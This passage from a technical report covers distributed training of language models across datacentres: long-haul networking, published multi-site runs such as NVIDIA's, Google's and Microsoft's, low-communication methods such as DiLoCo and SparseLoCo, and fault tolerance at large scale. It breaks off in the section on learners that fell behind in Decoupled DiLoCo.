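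Broadcom's Jericho4, a routing chip, and Cisco's 8223, a complete router, rely more on large buffers. Both date from 2025, handle 51.2 Tb/s and can encrypt traffic. Broadcom claims that Jericho4 can carry RDMA traffic without loss over more than 100 km, and Cisco advertises connections of up to 1,000 km.

If half of a 51.2 Tb/s router's ports face the long-haul link, storing one full round trip of traffic takes 3.2 gigabytes of memory at 100 km and 32 gigabytes at 1,000 km. Deep buffers are therefore a straightforward solution for sites in the same region, but links across a continent probably also need better congestion control. Buffers also add delay when packets queue in them.

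Shilov (2026), in *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*, reports that the chipmaker Marvell planned to send customers samples of new interconnects before the end of 2026. The suppliers' figures describe what the equipment can do on a link, but measuring how much it speeds up training requires an actual training run.

### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

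The evidence that distant sites can train one model together consists of networks that companies build between sites, published benchmark runs over such networks, and released models trained this way. A network shows only that the link exists. A benchmark can measure how much the distance slows training. A released model shows that an entire run succeeded, but developers seldom publish how far apart the sites were or how much time they lost.

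NVIDIA ran the clearest benchmark, training its 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 model in two ways. It first used 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago datacentre, then split the same number evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The GPUs achieved 51% of their theoretical speed at the single site and 49% across the two, so the two-site run was 96% as fast.

The measured round trip was 21 ms, twice the time light takes to travel through 2,000 km of fibre. The cable route was probably much longer than the straight line between the cities, and equipment along the way may have added some delay. Latency estimates based on map distances can therefore be much too low.

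Besides hierarchical all-reduce, NVIDIA used two techniques to limit the effect of the link. Each site kept its own full set of the running statistics needed to update the weights, so no chip had to fetch them from the other site. The software also split the data exchanged between sites into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

NVIDIA published neither the bandwidth of the link nor the batch size, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each GPU can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, like NVIDIA's H100, and each batch holds ten million tokens. A step at a single site then takes

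6 × (340 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ÷ (3,072 × 10¹⁵ × 0.51) ≈ 13 seconds

and the drop from 51% to 49% adds about half a second. The gradient contains 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per weight. If the sites had sent it without any overlap, they would have needed about 10 Tb/s to finish in that half second. If they had spread it evenly over the whole step, 0.4 Tb/s would have been enough. The true figure probably lies in between, and even the upper end is well within the capacity of one pair of fibres.

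The test is therefore good evidence that 1,000 km is no obstacle for a run of this size, but a larger run would be harder. NVIDIA suggests that its software could eventually join more than 500,000 GPUs across several datacentres. With the same model and batch size, that many GPUs would finish a step in about 80 ms. The signal's 10.5 ms one-way trip would then add 13% to every step, even with unlimited bandwidth. A batch ten times as large would reduce this to 1.3%, so the critical batch size matters here too.

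A short benchmark also provides little evidence about breakdowns over weeks of training. There was no need to test the finished model's quality, though, because synchronous training makes essentially the same updates at two sites as at one.

Other published tests, such as *GeoPipe*'s with 64 Huawei processors, are much smaller.

### Gemini and GPT-4.5

Google has the best-documented record of releasing models trained in more than one datacentre. Its first was Gemini Ultra, in 2023. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google joined superpods of 4,096 TPUs each for the run, and quotes the company citing space and power as reasons for using several facilities. *Gemini* reports that Google's network had low enough latency and enough bandwidth for ordinary synchronous training, which implies that Google did not need to reduce how often the sites exchanged gradients.

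Google repeated the approach with newer chips for Gemini 2.5. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a goodput of 93% for that run and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Goodput is the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps. These figures are not comparable with NVIDIA's 96%, which measures something else. Time lost to a broken chip lowers goodput, but a step slowed by data crossing a slow link still counts as useful. A run could therefore have a goodput of 97% and still be much slower than the same run at one site.

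Google has not published the distances between the Gemini 2.5 sites. Epoch AI suspects they were neighbouring buildings, and if so, the run is much weaker evidence about long-haul links. Patel and colleagues say that MegaScaler, Google's software for dividing synchronous runs, can spread a model over several campuses in the same region, so the distances could have been somewhat longer. One of Google's two main regions has three sites about 15 miles (24 km) apart, around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Over these distances, the delay would hardly matter even if each step lasted only a second.

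Both accounts are informed guesses by outsiders, and both suggest short distances between datacentres. The Gemini models show that synchronous training in several datacentres can produce a leading model, but not that it works across a continent.

The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is thinner. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, on why the company had to change its software. No single cluster had enough computing power, so "we had to go to multicluster training". This confirms that OpenAI needed more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5, but a cluster is a group of chips on one fast network, and two clusters can be in the same building. Tootoonchian doesn't say how far apart OpenAI's clusters were or give any measure of efficiency.

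### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has publicly done more than Google to join distant sites, but has published less about training on them. Its Fairwater datacentres in Wisconsin and Atlanta each use a single network designed for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Their two-storey buildings let Microsoft place racks above one another and keep the cables between them short.

A dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), connects the two sites to each other and to older Microsoft supercomputers. Microsoft laid some of the fibre new and repurposed some it had bought years before. It says the total is 120,000 miles, which increased its overall fibre mileage by more than a quarter in a year. Network operators normally count each strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft did the same, 120,000 miles would equal one cable of about 170 strands over the 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta,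 though the network covers much more of the country.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the AI WAN supported up to 400 Tb/s. Microsoft expects the Fairwater sites to train models with hundreds of trillions of weights. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient of a model with 100 trillion weights is 1.6 petabits, so sending it once would take four seconds even if the entire 400 Tb/s were available between two sites. Training such a model would need steps lasting many seconds, or more bandwidth than Guthrie described.

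Microsoft presents the network as a way for several sites to work on one training job, but its *Infinite scale* also describes using it to assign different kinds of work to different sites, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the production of training data. These tasks can use a long-haul link without exchanging gradients at every step. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, told the company's news site that developers would need to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". This suggests that in late 2025 Microsoft was preparing for such runs but had not yet carried out a large one.

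Microsoft's published results do not show a model trained across several sites. The company ran an industry benchmark on a single cluster of 8,192 GPUs of Fairwater's design, and trained its own MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 GPUs at one site. Fairwater is therefore evidence only that Microsoft has built the network, at a cost that makes sense only if it expects to use the network heavily.

### Other networks, and two sites 83 km apart

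Several other organisations have built or are building similar links. Sunkad and Baldonado describe a layer of switches that joins the sites of Meta's multi-site clusters, as well as regional networks for longer distances. They say Meta's new networking equipment supports its latest models, including Muse Spark, but they don't say that any of those models trained at more than one site. Internet2, which runs a network for American universities and research institutes, is building a separate one for training language models. WhiteFiber, a cloud company, sells computing time on two linked datacentres.

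| Network | What it joins | Distance | Published bandwidth | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI WAN | Wisconsin, Atlanta and older sites | About 1,100 km between the two Fairwater sites | Up to 400 Tb/s for the network | In use since 2025 |
| Meta's multi-site clusters | Sites within a cluster | Not published | "Petabit-scale" | Built |
| Internet2's AI network | Five American datacentre locations | More than 3,400 km in total | Over 138 Tb/s in total | Under construction |
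| WhiteFiber Continuum | Two datacentres | 83 km | 136 Tb/s | On sale since October 2026 |

In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume near-future bandwidth of 5 Pb/s between campuses in one region and 1 Pb/s between regions. Meta's network may be approaching that range, but the other published figures are well below it. Epoch AI's design needs 6 Pb/s on every link.

The WhiteFiber link is small by these standards, but its owners have published more about it. It runs over 12 strands of dark fibre, meaning fibre leased from a telecommunications company without any equipment attached. According to Lagonsin, Zayo owns the fibre. If all the strands are in use as six pairs, each pair carries about 23 Tb/s in each direction, which is near the bottom of the typical range.

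WhiteFiber (2026) reported an earlier test in July, in which the link reached 111.2 Tb/s using only part of the fibre's available spectrum. The company guaranteed the same 0.9 ms round trip that it now advertises. The test joined two clusters of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, according to StorageReview. The switches come from DriveNets, whose marketing director describes the design in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026). Their deep buffers hold the bursts of traffic that training produces, which gives congestion signals time to reach the senders. The buffering needed at this distance is modest, since the whole link carries about 15 gigabytes per round trip at 136 Tb/s.

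Haim overstates the novelty of WhiteFiber's link by writing that the consensus had always been that all the GPUs must be under one roof, because Google had trained Gemini Ultra in several datacentres three years earlier. WhiteFiber's achievement is to offer such a link to ordinary customers. Its published results cover bandwidth and latency but not the speed of a training run, so it is still unclear how closely the two sites match a single cluster in practice.

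The time-budget formulas give an idea of what the link could support. For a dense model, the exchange would add 5% to each step with about 64,000 GPUs in total, far more than in NVIDIA's test. For a mixture-of-experts model with 18 times as many total weights as active ones, the overhead would reach 5% at only about 3,500 GPUs. Both estimates assume batches of ten million tokens, H200 GPUs running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and no overlap between exchange and computation. A developer with a larger cluster could run part of the exchange during computation, lease more fibre, or have the sites exchange their work less often.

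## Letting sites work alone between exchanges

In low-communication training, each site takes a number of steps alone before the sites merge their work, which divides the traffic between them by that number. Most current versions descend from DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted it from federated learning, in which devices such as phones train a shared model without their data leaving them.

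### One round of DiLoCo

All sites begin a round with the same weights. Each site then takes *H* inner steps, where *H* is the sync interval and each step is an ordinary training step on a batch from the site's own share of the data. The update rule is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of that weight's step. The sites exchange nothing during these steps, so their weights come to differ.

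After *H* steps, each site works out how far its weights have moved:

outer gradient = weights at the last merge − weights now

If a weight has risen from 0.50 to 0.53, its outer gradient is −0.03. Subtracting the new value from the old one gives the outer gradient the same sign convention as an ordinary gradient, so an update rule can subtract it as usual.

The sites then average their outer gradients with an all-reduce, which is the only communication in the round. With *k* sites, the average is

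Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ *k*

Finally, every site applies the outer step to the weights from the last merge. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum here, a rule that remembers the direction of earlier rounds. In the form that *SNOO* (2025) gives, with the settings that worked best for Douillard and colleagues, it is

new momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + Δ

new weights = weights at the last merge − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new momentum)

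All sites have the same Δ and the same momentum, so they arrive at the same new weights without sending anything more.

An outer gradient is the same size as an ordinary gradient, with one number per weight. Most of the experiments used an interval of *H* = 500 steps, so the sites sent 500 times less data than in synchronous training. A longer interval reduces traffic further but tends to make the model worse. Each site keeps its own AdamW running averages, because sharing them would triple the traffic without significant improvement.

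### Why averaging alone does worse

The sites could just average their weights, which is the same as an outer step with no momentum and a factor of 1 instead of 0.7. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of outer momentum on a model with 512 million weights and an interval of 15 steps. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it, compared with 2.69 for synchronous training. Removing the momentum therefore made the gap with synchronous training about two and a half times as wide.

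The formulas show what momentum changes. Suppose a weight's average outer gradient is the same in every round. The momentum builds up to ten times Δ, and each outer step becomes

0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × 10Δ) = 7Δ

so the weight moves seven times as far as it would with averaging. If the outer gradient instead flips sign every round, the momentum mostly cancels and the step is only about 1.03Δ. The outer step therefore speeds up movement that persists from round to round, without amplifying movement that goes back and forth.

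Longer steps should help, because averaging cancels some of the random detours caused by each site's batches and leaves a shorter but more reliable movement. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best outer factor is sometimes greater than 1, and that momentum in the outer step reduces the harm from drift. The proofs assume a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, and a language model's loss is not convex. Douillard and colleagues also found that the outer step improved training at a single site, with no other copies to merge, so at least part of the benefit does not come from averaging.

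The same theory gives a rough estimate of the effect of drift. For plain averaging with a fixed total number of inner steps, the part of the error bound that comes from drift grows with the cube root of *H*. Raising *H* from 10 to 1,000 steps multiplies that part by about 4.6 and cuts the number of exchanges a hundredfold.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces average traffic but sends it in bursts. The link is idle for most of the round, then carries the whole outer gradient while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the method in three ways.

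The model is divided into fragments of three layers each, and every fragment has its own merge schedule. With two fragments and 100 steps between merges (*H* = 100), the sites merge one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350, so only half of the model crosses the link at a time. A model with 24 layers has eight three-layer fragments, which cuts the amount sent at once by a factor of eight.

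The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives a few steps later, each site calculates the merged fragment and blends it with its own newer version:

new fragment = *α* × local version + (1 − *α*) × merged version

The two count equally with *α* = 0.5, while *α* = 0 means the site discards the steps it took on that fragment during the transfer. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but the simulated gain in speed levelled off after about five, so the authors recommend no more than that.

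The third change was to send each value of the outer gradient in 4 bits. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so each value's size is rounded to the nearest power of two, which can change it by as much as a third. The sites add up the received values at 32-bit precision, which keeps further rounding errors out of the sum.

In a simulation of a model with 100 billion weights, synchronous training needed about 300 Gb/s between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gb/s. The simulation ignored limits on the networks inside each site.

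Merging one fragment at a time also saves memory on the chips. DiLoCo keeps two extra numbers per weight, the value at the last merge and the outer momentum, which add two-thirds to the memory taken up by the weights and AdamW's averages. Streaming DiLoCo needs these numbers on the chips only for the fragment it is merging and can leave the rest in ordinary server memory. For a model with 100 billion weights, this cuts the extra memory on the chips to about 2%.

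### A model with a trillion weights

Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion weights, each step takes 5 seconds, and gradients use 16 bits per weight. The gradient is then 16 terabits, and exchanging it at every step takes an average of

16 terabits ÷ 5 s = 3.2 Tb/s

in each direction. With *H* = 100 the sites exchange the same amount every 500 seconds, or 32 Gb/s on average. With 4-bit values the average falls to 8 Gb/s.

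The average rate is enough only if the sites can spread the data evenly over time. If they can train for five steps during an exchange, each exchange must finish within 25 seconds. The outer gradient is 4 terabits at 4 bits per weight, so sending it all at once would require 160 Gb/s. If the model has 60 layers, the sites can instead split the gradient into 20 fragments of three layers each and send one 200-gigabit fragment every five steps. At 8 Gb/s, each fragment finishes just as the next is due.

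| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth | Bandwidth to finish within 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 16 bits | 16 terabits | 5 s | 3.2 Tb/s | Too slow for this method |
| *H* = 100, 16 bits | 16 terabits | 500 s | 32 Gb/s | 640 Gb/s |
| *H* = 100, 4 bits | 4 terabits | 500 s | 8 Gb/s | 160 Gb/s |
| *H* = 100, 4 bits, 20 fragments | 200 gigabits | 25 s | 8 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |

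One 800 Gb/s channel on a single pair of fibres could carry a hundred times this traffic. Propagation delay no longer matters either, since even the 30 ms needed to cross an ocean is negligible next to 25 seconds. With more than two sites in a ring, each would send up to twice as much, and a larger cluster with shorter steps would need proportionally more bandwidth.

### Shrinking the message further

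Quantisation means storing each value in fewer bits. A common scheme for outer gradients calculates the mean and standard deviation of a block of values, divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into equal bins, and sends only each value's bin number. The sender adds a short table of the average value in each bin, which the receiver uses to convert the bin numbers back into values. Eight bits allow 256 bins, while two bits allow only four, which show little more than whether a value is above or below the mean and whether it is unusually far from it.

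Sparsification sends only some of the values. The usual choice is top-*k*, which keeps the *k* largest in each block, whether positive or negative. The message must also give their positions, which can take more space than the values themselves. SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096, so a position takes 12 bits. If it keeps 64 values per block at 2 bits each, the message contains

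64 × (12 + 2) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

or about 146 times less than at 32 bits per weight.

Dropping 98% of the values would lose a lot of information if the sites simply threw them away. With error feedback, each site instead keeps what it did not send in a buffer and adds it to the next outer gradient:

buffer = 0.95 × old buffer + outer gradient

message = largest values in the buffer, quantised

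new buffer = buffer − message

Suppose a weight's outer gradient is 0.3 in every round and only values above 1 are large enough to send. If we ignore the factor of 0.95, the buffer grows to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 over the first three rounds, and the site sends 1.2 in the fourth. Small but steady changes are therefore still sent, after a delay.

Adding top-*k* to ordinary DiLoCo works badly, even with error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum keeps pushing the few weights whose updates were sent, at the expense of the others. SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum. Its error-feedback buffers already carry over updates from earlier rounds, so they can serve much the same purpose. With top-*k*, 2-bit values worked as well as 32-bit ones, but training with 1-bit values failed.

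These results seem to conflict with the Streaming DiLoCo tests, in which lowering the precision did no harm but setting values to zero did. The results probably differ because those tests discarded the values they set to zero, whereas SparseLoCo saves them for later.

Sparse messages save less when sites work alone for longer, because more of the weights have changed substantially by the next exchange. With eight copies of the model and 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo did best when it sent 12.5% to 25% of the values. Sending 12.5% takes 1.75 bits per weight with the same encoding. In the example with a trillion weights, the average data rate would be 3.5 Gb/s, a little less than half of what 4-bit values need.

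Another option is low-rank compression, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two narrow ones. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million entries, but two tables of 10,000 by 100 have 2 million in total. *DiLoCoX* (2025) combines this method with quantisation and an error buffer.

Error feedback does not make every kind of compression work. Smirnova and Kravatskiy (2026), in *Sign compression for Muon*, study 1-bit messages with Muon, a newer update rule that treats each table of weights as a whole. They prove that training can fail if error feedback is applied to Muon's output, but works if it is applied to the gradient before Muon processes it.

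### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect tested DiLoCo in practice by training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens in 42 days. Thirty contributors on three continents supplied up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight GPUs (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*).

Each machine worked alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then all of them stopped to average their outer gradients at 8 bits per value. The report's introduction gives a range of one to seven minutes for this exchange, but the median in its detailed measurements rose with distance, from 103 seconds among machines in the United States to 382 seconds with Europe included and 469 seconds, almost eight minutes, worldwide. The machines therefore spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States, but only 83% when they were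 spread worldwide.

Much of the delay came from uneven internet connections. The machines formed a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange, and fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. The software measured the connections continuously and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. The private network that joined the machines also became a bottleneck between continents.

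*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest sign of progress since then. It reports that up to 20 participants at a time, again with at least eight GPUs each, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They used SparseLoCo and exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

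Compression accounts for only part of this improvement. At 0.22 bits per weight, a participant uploads about 2 gigabytes per round, compared with roughly 19 in INTELLECT-1's ring. But the participants choose different weights to send, and each downloads all the others' messages, up to 37 gigabytes in total, or about twice what an INTELLECT-1 machine received.

The downloads must therefore have been much faster. Lidin and colleagues give per-node limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, but at 110 Mb/s the upload alone would take 143 seconds. If the limits applied to each GPU instead, a participant could download at 4 Gb/s and finish in 60 to 75 seconds, which matches the reported time. Participants also exchanged files through a commercial storage service, so a slow connection between two of them no longer delayed the rest.

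Neither run overlapped its exchanges with training. Streaming DiLoCo could hide most of the remaining 70 seconds by overlapping the two. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers have since adapted DiLoCo to cope better with failures.

### What training needs from the fibre

Operators design long-haul links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Training may not need such a good link, because it already copes with noisy gradients and rounded values. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) estimates the link quality that training needs by simulating four sites that exchange outer gradients through a central hub over fibre.

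Most of the measurements come from a small network with 22,000 weights, which Reddy trained to completion eight times for each setting. The messages use a block format in which 32 values share one 8-bit scale, so each value needs only a few bits for its sign and its size relative to that scale. With 5 bits per value, the final loss was 0.4% higher than with a perfect link, and with 4 bits it was 1.8% higher. Reddy sets the requirement at 5 bits to keep the increase below about 1%.

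Sites could also miss 2% of rounds, equivalent to a week of downtime a year, with a penalty of 0.8%. The uncertainty is 1.3 percentage points, so the true penalty could be zero. Missing 10% of rounds raised the penalty to 2.4%. These figures may overstate the penalty for language models. In the original DiLoCo tests, even a 50% chance of losing each site's outer gradient raised perplexity by only 2.1%. Perplexity measures prediction error and grows exponentially with the loss, and here the increase was equivalent to less than 1% of the loss.

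The scale bits are the exception to this tolerance. An error in a value's own bits does limited damage, but an error in a scale can make 32 values far too large. All eight runs broke down when one scale bit in a thousand was wrong and the errors were scattered. No runs broke down when the same number of errors came in long bursts, because they affected far fewer messages. An operator who relaxes error correction would still have to protect the scales, or discard any message in which they might be wrong.

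Rounding errors can also build up if the hub keeps precise weights while the sites apply a rounded update, because their copies of the model drift apart. With 4-bit values, the penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. It disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites, which requires no extra data.

Over 1,000 km, sending each value in 5 bits instead of 16 triples the number of values that one wavelength can carry, to 158 billion per second. At that rate, an update for a trillion weights takes just over six seconds. Designing the link for 2% downtime raises the rate by only another 6%. Quantisation already provides most of the saving on ordinary links, so developers have little to gain from special, less reliable ones.

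The exact number of bits per value that a large language model needs is still unknown, but the evidence supports a range of 1 to 5. All the results come from simulation, and Reddy assumed how often the signal weakens and how well error correction works. A language model with 70 million weights tolerated even 1-bit values, but Reddy trained it only once per setting and stopped after 340 rounds, far from completion. The same 1-bit format failed on the small network when training ran to the end. The most informative measurement, on a large model late in training, is missing.

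### Merging with only some of the sites

Even with small messages, DiLoCo makes all sites wait until they have a common average. One slow link delays everyone, and one broken link can force the sites to start the exchange again. Gossip methods avoid this by letting each site average with only a few others, which change from round to round. The sites' copies of the model never match exactly, but repeated mixing keeps them close. When eight sites average in random pairs, one round removes a little over half of the squared distance between the copies and their overall average.

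Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, split the merge into two operations, Mix1 and Mix2, so that the sites can do one of them in the background. Each can be an average over all sites, an average within pairs, or nothing at all. In each round:

mixed weights = Mix1(site's weights after its last outer step)

mixed outer gradient = Mix2(site's outer gradient)

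new weights = outer step from the mixed weights, using the mixed outer gradient

A site begins its next *H* inner steps from its own unmixed weights without waiting for Mix1, because the mixed weights only have to arrive before the next outer step. The site does have to wait for Mix2, which needs the outer gradient from the inner steps that have just ended. If Mix2 averages over all sites, Mix1 has no effect and the method is ordinary DiLoCo.

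In this method, every outer step uses the latest round's work, but the sites begin each round from slightly different weights, which makes their outer gradients noisier. With the overlap in Streaming DiLoCo, by contrast, an average arrives after the sites have continued training, so it is slightly out of date.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, using eight GPUs and 100 steps between exchanges. They simulated what share of the time the GPUs would spend computing if the links ran at 200 Mb/s.

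| Method | What the GPUs wait for | Perplexity (lower is better) | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | Average over all, every step | 14.85 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | Average over all, every 100 steps | 15.52 | 53% |
| Mix1 over all, Mix2 in pairs | Average within pairs | 15.60 | 66% |
| Mix1 over all, no Mix2 | Nothing | 15.91 | 100% |

Removing all waiting would cut the time to train on a trillion tokens from 29 weeks to 16, with somewhat higher perplexity. However, none of these runs compressed their messages. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would raise the share of time DiLoCo spends computing from 53% to about 82%, so the new method would save much less time.

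Compression is harder to combine with gossip than with DiLoCo. In DiLoCo, all sites start from the same weights, so a site can send the change in its weights. In gossip, they start from different weights, so adding one site's change to another site's weights gives the wrong result. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the actual values of selected weights, corrected by error feedback, so any partner can use them. With 16 copies of a model, a copy can contact four partners per round and send an eighth of a model's worth of values in total, whereas a ring all-reduce would require it to send almost two models' worth. In an experiment with 32 copies of a model with 134 million weights, SPICE reached a lower loss than the other gossip methods tested.

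Gossip is most useful to volunteer projects with many participants and unreliable connections. A company that connects two sites gains nothing from random pairs, because there is only one possible pair.

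## Failures, slow sites and mixed hardware

In DiLoCo, one broken or slow site can hold up the rest at every merge. In ordinary synchronous training this can happen at every step, and the time lost increases with the number of chips.

### Why large runs stop so often

If chips fail independently of one another, then

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

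If each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with eight chips runs for about six and a half weeks between failures. A cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

A failure wastes far more than the broken chip's own time. In synchronous training, all the chips stop, rebuild their connections and go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and of the update rule's running statistics. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe what this costs at Meta. With 32,000 GPUs, training took up 95% to 97% of the time. With 100,000 they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves

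(18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

of the time for training. Even this is generous, because it leaves out the steps that the chips have to repeat after going back to the checkpoint.

Restarts also take longer in larger clusters. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data again.

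### The best results at a single site

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that training took up as much as 97% of the time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, a high share for a smaller cluster. ByteDance keeps standby machines that have already passed their checks, so a replacement can start quickly. Its system can also undo recent changes to the training code, because engineers edit the code during a run and sometimes break it.

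Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is a more relevant comparison for the largest runs. It has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings on one campus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports goodput above 85% when Meta pretrained its Muse Wonder models, and above 90% during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, and Meta has since raised this to more than 54,000. At that rate, a run on the million GPUs Meta plans for Prometheus would still be interrupted about every three minutes.

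Meta limits the damage from failures partly by keeping spare chips in every rack. Each rack joins 72 GPUs so closely that one failure could stop them all. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), 64 of them work at any time and the other eight are "hot" spares. Training still stops when a GPU fails, but a replacement is ready in the same rack. This leaves a ninth of the GPUs doing no training. If Meta's 85% counts only the active GPUs, the figure for all installed GPUs is about 76%.

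Meta also removes failed copies of the model from the run. With data parallelism, the remaining copies can repeat the interrupted step and carry on. Salpekar and colleagues describe such a system, with 10 to 20 copies, each inside a single building. It treats a GPU as failed if it doesn't respond for 60 seconds. The healthy copies then form a new all-reduce group while the failed copy gets a replacement machine and restarts.

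Bringing that copy back is harder, because the others have kept training. Suppose they are about to compute step 100. While they do so, the returning copy fetches the weights from the end of step 99 directly from healthy copies. It has processed no data, so it contributes a gradient of zero. The all-reduce gives every copy the same total, and every copy applies it to the same weights, so the returning copy finishes step 100 with the same weights as the rest. If the fetch takes less than one step, no copy has to wait.

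In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues could run only one experiment at that size. In a test with 256 GPUs, they found no significant loss of model quality, even though the amount of data per step varies as copies leave and return.

The Prometheus figures are roughly consistent with this test. Meta has not published the number of GPUs in the Muse Wonder run, but a run on 100,000 would have been interrupted every 28 minutes. Losing 15% of the time would then mean losing about four minutes per interruption.

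*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving several groups of chips overlapping shares of the data, so that if one group fails, another can supply its gradient. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with simply duplicating the work. However, it still requires two to three times as much computing as training without redundancy, a much larger overhead than that of Meta's spare chips.

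### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Meta's healthy copies still have to finish every step together, so a slow copy delays the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement too. It builds on Streaming DiLoCo, in which sites merge one fragment of the model at a time.

The developer divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. The chips in a learner train synchronously with each other but never wait for another learner. A central program, the syncer, holds the reference copy of the weights and the outer momentum. It only does simple arithmetic on weights, so it can run on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than training chips.

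In Google's tests, the model had 24 fragments and the syncer merged one per step, so each fragment was merged once every 24 steps. After each step, a learner copies its weights to ordinary server memory. It also reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. The syncer can then fetch the fragment it needs from that copy while the learner's chips work on the next step.

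The syncer merges once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported, and it gives missing learners a weight of zero. Most of the tests used a quorum of one, so a single working learner could keep the run going.

A quorum of one has an obvious drawback, which is that the fastest learner might often merge alone. The syncer therefore adds a grace window, a short wait for other learners to report. The window has to fit into the time that learners allow for the exchange, which was two steps in these tests:

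slack = 2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to merge and send

If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum takes 2 seconds, and merging and sending take another 5, the slack is 3 seconds. The syncer waits for only part of the slack, to leave a safety margin. The wait doesn't slow training, because the learners keep working in the meantime.

Learners that have been running at different speeds have done different amounts of work, so the syncer weights their contributions:

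weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose a healthy learner has taken 24 steps of one million tokens each. A second was offline half the time and took 12 such steps. A third lost half its chips and took 24 steps of half a million tokens each. Their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. The second and third learners processed the same number of tokens, but the third gets half the weight of the second because it used smaller batches.

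For most of the model, the syncer averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately, so that the size of the outer step does not depend on how many learners take part. Outer gradients from different learners are almost at right angles, so a plain average of four equally long ones has only about 50% of their length, and a plain average of eight has about 35%. After averaging, the syncer takes the outer step and sends the new fragment to every connected learner, which replaces its own version with the new one.

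### Bringing back a learner that fell behind

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with its old weights. New fragments arrive one by one and replace them within one full cycle of merges.

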